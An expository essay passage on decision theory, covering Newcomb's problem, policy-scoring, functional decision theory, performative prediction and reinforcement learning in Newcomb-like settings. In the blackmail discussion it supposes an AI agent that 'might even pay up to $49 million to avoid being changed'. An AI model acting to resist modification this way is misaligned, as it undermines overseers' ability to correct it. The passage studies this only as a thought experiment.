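The first policy has the highest *W*, so an agent that scores policies leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the predictor was right more than about 50.03% of the time.

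Nobody disputes the table. Before the prediction, a causal or evidential decision theorist would sign a binding contract to follow the first row. MacDermott and his co-authors would argue for scoring policies on the grounds that an agent can get the same money without a contract, by acting as it would have bound itself to act.

The wording of the prediction matters here. In some versions, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box, without specifying what the agent sees. An agent could then resolve to take one box only if the million is missing, which would make every prediction about it wrong. One philosopher avoids this by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. That forecast is about the agent's policy, so the agent can't make it wrong by reacting to the contents.

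### A node for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues draw these problems as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, the decision and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff. An ordinary graph also needs a common cause, such as the agent's predisposition, to explain why the decision and the prediction tend to match.

A more systematic approach is to use a mechanised causal graph, which gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, that fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from this rule to the prediction's mechanism represents the predictor's insight into the agent.

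The objectives then correspond to different operations on one graph:

- For *U*, the agent sets the decision itself. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction.
- For *V*, the agent treats its decision as evidence. It infers what its decision rule must be, and from that what the predictor probably did.
- For *W*, the agent sets the decision rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

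The transparent version adds an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees what the predictor did. An evidential decision theorist already knows the prediction, so she can no longer learn anything about it from her decision rule. An agent that scores policies ignores the observation while choosing its rule, so the rule's effect on the prediction still counts. Choosing a rule and ignoring the observation are both necessary. An agent that chose a rule but first took the full box as given would still take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues call the combination updatelessness, since the agent doesn't update its beliefs on what it sees before choosing a policy.

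### Two copies of one program

Scoring policies doesn't settle every case. Suppose an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. The agent should defect if choosing a policy changes only its own behaviour, because the other program will act the same either way. It should cooperate if choosing a policy changes what the source code does wherever it runs, because the other program's behaviour will then change too.

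The second reading is the basis of functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Its followers choose as though they were fixing the output of their decision procedure everywhere it operates, including in a twin or a predictor's simulation. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a policy-scoring form of causal decision theory with a logical notion of cause in place of a physical one. This gives them six theories:

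| What the agent scores | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, evidentially | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Actions, by physical causes | Both | Both | Defect |
| Actions, by logical causes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Policies, evidentially | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Policies, by physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| Policies, by logical causes (functional decision theory) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

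The drawback of functional decision theory is that nobody knows how to measure a logical effect. Measuring *V* only requires watching similar agents and recording what they choose and what they get. To measure *U*, an experimenter can assign actions at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. To measure *W* with physical causes, the experimenter can assign decision rules at random. But no experiment corresponds to changing what an algorithm outputs everywhere at once, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that they can't say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what it needs to know.

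They suggest scoring policies evidentially instead. This requires knowing only how decision rules correlate with outcomes, and it seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Needing only correlations is a practical advantage for a designer, because agents with different rules are easier to compare than worlds with different logic.

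### Which theory would a policy-maker teach?

People on both sides of the dispute claim that their theory performs better, often without defining performance. Sjölander (2026) proposes a definition in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. His causal models include one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for its beliefs about the world. He then imagines a policy-maker who can set everybody's decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which choice would produce the highest average utility.

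If agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their utility only through their actions, causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory. Agents do better still under what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, where each maximises its own utility rather than an action's average effect in the population. Suppose smoking would make 60% of people better off and 40% worse off, with a utility of 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. Causal decision theorists in Sjölander's sense would all smoke and average 0.6, while personal decision theorists would smoke only if it made them better off and average 1.

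Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because the predictor may be able to detect the theory itself, for instance from the agent's eye movements or neural activity. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the policy-maker switches everybody from evidential to causal decision theory. The switch earns each agent *x* and costs it Δ*z* on average, so causal decision theory wins if

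Δ < *x/z*,

which is 0.001 with the usual amounts.

Δ is different from the predictor's accuracy. Neal's predictor, which sorted people by facts such as birthplace, was right 77% of the time. But if teaching people a new decision theory left their birthplaces and the predictor's statistics unchanged, Δ would be zero, and causal decision theorists would get $1,000 more. For a predictor that runs the agent's code, Δ could be close to 1. So a designer would learn more by changing the agent's decision rule and checking whether the predictions change than by studying the predictor's past record.

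Sometimes a random policy is best. Suppose the clear box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $2,000 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes with probability *p*, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty with probability *p*². Always taking only the opaque box pays $2,000, and always taking both pays $1,000. Taking both a quarter of the time pays $250 + $2,000 × 15/16 = $2,125 on average. In the standard story the predictor punishes randomising, which removes this advantage.

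Sjölander answers the policy-maker's question, but a two-boxer can agree with his answer and still say that someone already facing the boxes should take both. He also considers only agents who choose once and act independently.

### Rules and discretion

Economists had the same difficulty with real policy-makers. In the 1970s many of them proposed using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, to manage the economy. At each date the government would take the best action for the current situation. Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this gives poor results even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do, because people base today's decisions partly on what they expect the government to do later. Economic planning is therefore a game against rational people, whereas control theory assumes a game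 against nature.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect their houses with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It could have avoided the expense by outlawing building there, or by convincing people that it would not build dams. Patents work similarly. Once somebody has invented something, it is most efficient to let everybody use it freely, but a government that always did so would discourage inventors.

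The mathematics is short. Let *x₁* be what people do this year, *g₂* what the government does next year and *S* the social objective. When next year comes, the government takes *x₁* as given and chooses the *g₂* that maximises *S*. If it could have chosen *g₂* at the start, it would also have counted

(effect of *g₂* on *x₁*) × (total effect of *x₁* on *S*).

The two choices generally coincide only if this product is zero, which happens when people don't anticipate the government's action or when their response to it doesn't matter. If the government waits to choose, it leaves this term out, just as an agent that maximises *U* in front of the boxes leaves out the effect of its policy on the prediction.

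Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), where λ is a positive constant. Inflation therefore reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expected.

Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. In Weber's account of Broome's example, the government chooses whether to expand the money supply, and the public forecasts its choice. Kydland and Prescott's model produces Broome's ranking with these made-up figures: natural unemployment is 5%, λ is 1/2, an expansion causes 2% inflation, and the social cost is the square of inflation plus eight times unemployment.

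| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Higher employment (best), cost 36 | Inflation (third), cost 44 |
| Don't expand | No change (second), cost 40 | Recession (worst), cost 48 |

Expanding lowers the loss by 4 whatever the public expects, so it is the dominant action, like taking both boxes. But a public that forecasts correctly will expect the expansion, and the government ends up with a loss of 44, compared with 40 if it could bind itself not to expand. With these figures, not expanding is the better policy if the public is right more than three-quarters of the time.

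Kydland and Prescott's argument is good evidence that whole policies matter when other people respond to them, but weaker evidence that an agent should follow the best policy when nothing binds the agent to it. They recommend rules, and a causal decision theorist would also vote for a rule before the public forms its expectations. They blame the bad outcome on the lack of a mechanism that makes later policy-makers consider how their choices affected earlier expectations. A central banker who scores whole policies could supply that mechanism, but only if the public can tell that she scores them that way. If people think she scores single actions and expect an expansion, she causes a recession by withholding it.

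### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

When critics object that two-boxers end up poorer, two-boxers reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded more generally that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed with Gibbard and Harper about taking both boxes, but he asked whether one-boxers have to accept their moral. He imagined a predictor that switches sides and leaves the million only for people whom it expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. No such predictor is possible:

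- If the theory condemned taking one box, doing so would be strong evidence of a million, and the theory would recommend it.
- If it condemned taking both, the same would be true of taking both.
- If it condemned neither, there would never be a million, and taking both would be better by $1,000.

So a predictor can openly reward a choice that causal decision theorists consider irrational, but not one that evidential decision theorists consider irrational. Both views are consistent, and Lewis, with some regret, called the result a standoff.

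Evidential decision theorists lose this protection when the boxes are transparent. They take both boxes and expect $11,000, so followers of functional decision theory can ask them why they aren't rich. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Gibbard and Harper by rejecting the label "irrational". Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who disagrees with them, says the intuition behind their theory is that the supposedly irrational choice in such cases is rational.

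We can't settle the matter by wealth alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that any decision theory will lose to another in a situation that pays people simply for using the other one. Newcomb's problem is less arbitrary, because the predictor pays agents it expects to take one box, however they come to that choice. A causal decision theorist with a brain lesion that made her take one box could collect the million.

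Gibbard and Harper's answer is much less convincing for someone designing an agent than for someone already choosing between the boxes. A designer who acts before the prediction can influence it, so even a causal decision theorist would design the agent to take one box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a program that uses causal decision theory and is about to be copied, then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. By the standards of causal decision theory, the program should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied. Once the copy exists, each program will treat the other's choice as independent of its own, so neither will rewrite itself to cooperate.

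### Accepting a known loss

A more troubling objection is that an agent that scores policies will sometimes knowingly do something that leaves it worse off. The philosopher David Gauthier, an early advocate of choosing this way, faced the same objection to his ethics. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) notes that Gauthier concedes that acting morally may be worse for us, and that we may know it.

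Soares and Fallenstein give an example with higher stakes than the $1,000 in the transparent box. A researcher who can predict an AI agent's behaviour from its source code can release a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if fairly sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent at least $50 million, so a causal decision theorist pays, and the researcher can foresee this. An agent that scores policies refuses to pay, and a researcher who predicts this correctly will not release the virus. But if the researcher wrongly expects payment and releases it, the agent loses at least $150 million when it could have lost $100 million.

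The reply is that the agent should consider how often this will happen. If the researcher has a 1% chance of misjudging either kind of agent, refusing costs $1.5 million on average and paying costs $99 million. Refusing is the cheaper policy as long as the error rate is below 40%. Soares and Fallenstein also say that the agent in a sense acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. This is literally true if the researcher runs a detailed enough simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. If the researcher uses a cruder method, the agent may know that the virus is real, and then only the argument from averages supports refusing.

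The averages depend on how blackmailers respond to policies, which task descriptions usually omit. Some blackmailers may threaten everybody without predicting anything, and refusing them only makes matters worse. If a fraction *s* of blackmailers predict perfectly and the rest always release the virus, refusing costs 150(1 − *s*) million dollars on average and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is better only if *s* is above 1/3. An agent that maximises *W* would pay if it thought good predictors were rarer than that, so scoring policies doesn't commit it to refusing every threat.

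When the researcher got the code also matters. In another version, the researcher copied the agent's original code before the agent could rewrite itself. A causal decision theorist then sees no point in becoming an agent that refuses, because nothing it does now can affect the old code the researcher is studying. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed. Scoring policies by their physical effects doesn't help. The agent has to recognise that the old code, when the researcher works through it, will reach the same conclusion as the agent itself. Functional decision theory relies on this logical connection, which nobody has fully formalised.

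Scoring policies can also save an agent from paying for good news. In a third story, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher learns whether there is a scandal and sends a letter asking the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal, so it pays. That policy costs $100.2 million on average across all cases, compared with $0.6 million for refusing, because paying never prevents a scandal. An agent that scores policies therefore refuses, as does a causal decision theorist.

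### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist merely wins less than she could have, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which she voluntarily hands over money. A seller offers her two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both of them think his prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

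Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the money. He should expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, so evidential decision theorists buy nothing. But a causal decision theorist uses the probabilities he assigned before choosing. The seller must have put money in at least one box, since she can't have predicted that he would buy both. So he must think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing the money. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he pays $1 for it.

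Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this into a sure loss. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to buying nothing on Tuesday, and he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, even though he could have lost nothing by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3 and still make a profit. People aren't hard to predict that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

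A buyer who tossed a coin would expect to gain at least $0.50 if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and a seller who sees him toss one could empty both boxes.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a different form of causal decision theory, under which an option must be best according to the agent's beliefs at the time of choice. So the buyer can't rationally settle on either box, because once he is about to buy it he should expect it to be empty. He can't settle on buying nothing either, since he would then expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how that indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. Whether a learning agent would reach this state of indecision is a separate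 question.

This answers Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument when the buyer is hard to predict. It works less well for a program whose code the seller has, because she can predict which option it will settle on. Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable in that case. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. A designer still needs an answer, because the program will do something. Scoring policies gives a definite one, which is to buy nothing, or to toss a coin if the seller can't predict the result and won't punish the buyer for tossing it.

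Schwarz finds an example by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow harder to dismiss. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. If the agent has taken A and expects to keep it, it should think B contains $100, so swapping would gain it $40. If it expects to swap, it should think A contains the debt and B nothing, so swapping would lose it $60 but keeping A would lose it $100. Either way, a causal decision theorist swaps and will probably end up $60 poorer, while an evidential decision theorist keeps the box and breaks even.

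Schwarz accepts that causal decision theorists should swap. He says the game is biased against them, because the predictor puts a $100 debt in the first box they take, while an evidential decision theorist's first box holds $0. This is Gibbard and Harper's defence from Newcomb's problem, and it is just as consistent here. But the causal decision theorist can see before she starts that keeping her first box would be the better plan. She can't carry out that plan, because once she holds the box, swapping looks better whatever she expects to do.

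## What does a learning agent settle on when the world responds to its policy?

Designers usually let an agent learn by trial and error rather than program a decision theory into it, and whether the agent takes one box or two depends on how it learns. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

Value-based methods such as Q-learning do this by estimating what each action is worth in each situation. In the simplest case, the agent faces the same situation in every round and its actions have no later effects. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it updates its estimate *Q(a)*:

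*Q(a)* ← (1 − α) · *Q(a)* + α · *r*

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 4 rises to 4.5 after a reward of 9. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also has to explore to find out whether a neglected action is better. An ε-greedy agent tries another action with a small probability ε. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and a temperature setting controls how much more.

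The method assumes that an action is worth the same whether the agent takes it always or hardly ever. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this is false. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The car will probably learn that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower trips, but it will have measured this for a car that is careful only half the time. If a company then puts many careful cars on the road, other drivers will learn that these cars always give way and will start cutting them off.

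### Newcomb-like decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomb-like decision process, in which these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy. This model is broader than a game because the others who respond to the policy don't have to be rational. For example, it can include drivers who misjudge the risk of a crash or have only a rough idea of how the car behaves.

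Most of their results are for continuous processes, where a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. They think this is often realistic, because someone with the agent's code may be unable to read off its exact probabilities but can estimate them by running it many times.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor, who knows the policy, fills the opaque box with the same probability *p*. The expected rewards are

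- one box: 10*p*
- both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- the policy as a whole: *p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one under every policy, but the policy's average reward rises from 5 to 10 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. A learner that starts at *p* = 1/2 finds that one box earns 5 and both earn 10, so it takes both more often. When *p* has fallen to 0.1, one box earns 1 and both earn 6. The learner keeps finding that both boxes earn more, while its average reward falls from 7.5 to 5.5 and eventually to 5. At that point it has no external regret but a policy regret of 5 per round.

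### Ratifiable policies

Some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act is still the best one given that the agent has chosen it. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to learning. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected value when the agent follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes.

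If a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is provably strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often, provided two conditions hold. The probability that the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value must approach 1, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. Q-learning and similar methods meet the second condition in continuous processes if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

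The proof is by contradiction. If the agent had settled on a policy under which some other action was better, it would eventually discover this by exploring and switch. For example, an agent that had settled on taking one box would sometimes try both, get 15 instead of 10, and change its policy.

The requirement is weaker for an agent that stops exploring, because only the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including one-boxing. An agent that happened to take one box early on and never again tried both could therefore keep earning 10 indefinitely. It would do better than a more thorough learner because it had never discovered that two boxes pay more.

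Every continuous Newcomb-like process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but learners don't always find it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. The rewards push a softmax agent away from this policy whenever it gets close, and they prove that an agent that lowers its temperature slowly will almost surely never settle on any policy.

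### Death in Damascus

A better-known example with no stable choice of a single action is Death in Damascus, a story from Gibbard and Harper. Death will come for the agent tomorrow and has already chosen a city, either Damascus or Aleppo, by predicting where the agent will be. Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability *p*, and Death does too, the expected rewards are

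- Damascus: 10(1 − *p*)
- Aleppo: 10*p*
- the policy as a whole: 20*p*(1 − *p*)

The two cities are equally good only at *p* = 1/2, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy agent can't settle on it, because it always strongly favours one city. With ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.2 per round. Whenever it learns that the other city looks safer, it moves, and Death follows it there.

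Softmax agents can learn to randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and it earns about 6.7. In at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each cooling schedule, the agents reliably learned this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

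The results were different in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each throw with the same probability as the agent. In five runs, ε-greedy agents kept switching throws in longer and longer cycles. Softmax agents didn't appear to settle either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent can converge here.

The agents do better in this game by not converging. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each throw a third of the time, which scores −3 on average. This is the worst policy available, because it makes draws as rare as possible and a loss is ten times as large as a win. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and gets 0. The ε-greedy agents lose little, because they and their opponent make the same throw most of the time.

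Ratifiable policies therefore range from the best available to the worst:

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policy | Average reward | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | 5 | One box | 10 |
| Up/Down game with a visible policy | Down | 2 | Up with probability just over 1/3 | Almost 11/3 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
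| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | Each throw a third of the time | −3 | Always the same throw | 0 |

There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent and a copy with the same policy each choose A or B, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, though always choosing B earns half as much. In symmetric games against an opponent that follows the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the ones that form a Nash equilibrium when both sides follow them. A value-based learner can therefore settle only on defection in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy.

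### Predicting the policy or predicting the action

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy *q*, even if the agent tries to randomise. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary Markov decision process. With their payoffs, taking one box earns an expected 10*q* and taking both earns 15 − 10*q*, so taking one box is better when *q* is above 0.75. A value-based learner will learn this.

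*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) simulates a problem of this kind, in which an underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak. If a forecast said "repair", the robot loses 2,000 by repairing and 1,000 by doing nothing. Otherwise, it loses 4,000 by repairing and 3,000 by doing nothing. For a given forecast, doing nothing always loses 1,000 less, like taking both boxes. The forecast matches the robot's actual choice with a fixed probability, and the threshold is again 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged across 50 runs, two simple value-based learners learned to repair the leak when the forecast was accurate enough and to leave it when it was not. Close to the threshold, one of them chose more or less at random.

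So the same learning method and the same payoffs can train an agent to take one box or both. The explanation lies in what happens when the agent explores. Suppose that it currently takes both boxes 99% of the time, with the payoffs of 5 and 10:

| | Predictor foresees each action | Predictor knows only the policy |
|---|---|---|
| How often the prediction is right | 100% | 98% |
| Average reward for one box | 10 | 0.1 |
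| Average reward for both boxes | 5 | 5.1 |

If the predictor foresees each action, the opaque box is full on the rare occasions when the agent takes only that box. A predictor that knows only the policy can't tell when those occasions will occur, so even then the agent nearly always finds the box empty. The predictor is still right 98% of the time, because the agent nearly always takes both boxes.

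What the agent learns therefore depends again on the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and its accuracy about two-boxers. With these payoffs, the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.5 for one-boxing to look better to the learner. If the predictor knows only the policy, the accuracies are *p* and 1 − *p*, which always add up to 1.

The agent learns to behave like a causal decision theorist if the predictor can't foresee its random exploration, and like an evidential one if the predictor can. Bell and colleagues think unforeseeable exploration is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can predict the probabilities of its pseudo-random choices but not the choices themselves. But a predictor that also knew the seed of the program's random number generator could foresee each action.

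A simulation of Newcomb's problem can easily get this wrong. The simplest way to program a predictor with 90% accuracy is to wait for the agent's action and then draw a prediction that matches it nine times out of ten. An agent trained this way will take one box. If the real predictor will only have studied the agent's policy, the simulation has trained a different response from the one that the agent would learn on the job. (In this case the mistake is profitable.)

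Old data can have a similar effect for a while. Suppose the agent takes one box 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 10% of the time for the next 1,000, against a predictor that knows the current policy. In each half, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. But over the 2,000 rounds, taking one box averages 8.2 and taking both averages 6.8, because the agent mostly took one box when the opaque box was usually full. An agent that averaged its whole history would move back towards taking one box, though it couldn't stay there if it kept exploring.

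An agent can avoid these problems by assigning values to policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). They used a Newcomb problem with 1 in the transparent box, 10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor that reads the agent's policy but is sometimes wrong. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy in that range. A learner that valued actions would move towards taking both boxes at any accuracy. However, the agent had nothing to learn. It did well because Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, whereas most task descriptions don't say how others will respond.

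### Models that change their own data

Models that only make predictions have the same difficulty if people act on those predictions. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Banks usually deal with such shifts by retraining the model on newer data.

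Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A stable model resembles a ratifiable policy because each is the best choice when its effects on the world are held fixed.

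A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the frequency of heads by 0.2 points. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

| Model | Forecast of heads | True frequency | Average error |
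|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained once, starting from 50% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, but its error is not as low as it could be. The optimal model exaggerates the chance of heads, because this makes heads more common and the coin easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only best by the chosen measure of error, and a bank that wanted honest forecasts might reasonably prefer the stable model. The gap in error between the two models can be much larger in other cases. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this literature, a model can make perfect predictions of this kind and still score arbitrarily badly.

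Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The stable model is then close to the optimal one, at a distance at most proportional to the strength of the response. If the data respond too strongly, retraining can cycle without settling. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, which are completely wrong every time, much like the ε-greedy agent in Damascus. Forecasting 1/2 would reduce the squared error from 1 to 1/4.

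The distinction also applies to loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. The bank's optimal model is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose, because the applicants respond only after the bank has committed to it. A bank that just keeps retraining gives up part of the advantage of moving first.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

Policy-gradient methods don't have to choose the action with the highest estimated value. They adjust the policy's probabilities in small steps, in whatever direction seems to increase the average reward. In Newcomb's problem, let *q₁(p)* be the expected reward for one box and *q₂(p)* the expected reward for both. The policy earns

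*W(p)* = *p* · *q₁(p)* + (1 − *p*) · *q₂(p)*,

and its slope is

*W′(p)* = [*q₁(p)* − *q₂(p)*] + [*p* · *q₁′(p)* + (1 − *p*) · *q₂′(p)*].

The first bracket is the effect of taking one box more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same. The second is the effect of the changed policy on the predictor. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the first bracket is −5 and the second is +10, so the slope is +5 and the agent should take one box more often.

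The standard policy-gradient formula contains only the first bracket. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the formula treats everything except the policy as constant. An agent that uses it in Newcomb's problem therefore moves towards taking both boxes, as a value-based learner does. The missing bracket corresponds to the term that Kydland and Prescott's government ignores when it waits to choose its policy.

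In Death in Damascus, though, the standard formula works well. The first bracket there is 10 − 20*p*, which moves the agent towards *p* = 1/2 from either side. With small enough steps, the agent can approach this even mixture, which an ε-greedy agent cannot do.

To include the second bracket, the agent needs to know how rewards and transitions would change if its policy changed. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole slope by trying slightly different policies. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could use *p* = 0.45 for a while and then *p* = 0.55. It would earn 7.25 and 7.75 on average, which gives a slope of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The agent doesn't have to know the predictor's goals or methods, but it must use each policy long enough for the predictor to respond.

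Chen and Huang say that earlier work on performative reinforcement learning, which began in 2023, had aimed only at stable policies. Researchers had extended it to environments that adjust gradually, to contaminated data and to several competing agents. In all of this work, the agent repeatedly solved an ordinary learning problem with the latest response held fixed, and the result could fall short of the best policy by a constant amount. Chen and Huang's method is the first proven to get arbitrarily close to the best policy in a reasonable number of steps. It also did better than repeated retraining in a simulation.

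The proof requires the response to be smooth, which rules out the Up/Down game with a visible random commitment. It also requires the agent to receive a bonus for acting randomly, and the stronger the response, the larger this bonus must be. The "best" policy is the one that scores highest with the bonus included, so in a strongly responsive environment it may not be the one the principal wanted. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. A simulator can run these evaluations quickly, but a fleet of cars would take much longer because other drivers would have to get used to each new driving style before the company could measure its effect.

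Bell and colleagues mention the alternative of learning a function that predicts the average reward of any policy. In principle this avoids the failures of value-based learning, but they couldn't say how practical it would be.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that plans with a learned model of the world still faces this problem if its own policy affects the data. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) considers agents that refit their model after every period of acting. Each policy produces the data used to refit the model, and the agent then uses that model to plan its next policy. This is the same loop as in performative reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open whether the loop converges.

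Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose a larger change, in which agents model a universe that includes themselves and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent starts out uncertain about what it will do, so its choice can be evidence about how similar agents will choose. Agents may be similar because they are copies of the same AI model or have learned similar solutions to the same task.

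As a result, these agents reason like evidential decision theorists and cooperate with an identical copy in a prisoner's dilemma, where a value-based learner could settle only on defection.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) cites a well-known result that Bayesian learners in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives the others' actual policies some probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents instead approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including those about how its own behaviour relates to that of others. These beliefs can be wrong, so an agent might cooperate because it overestimates how similar another agent is to itself.

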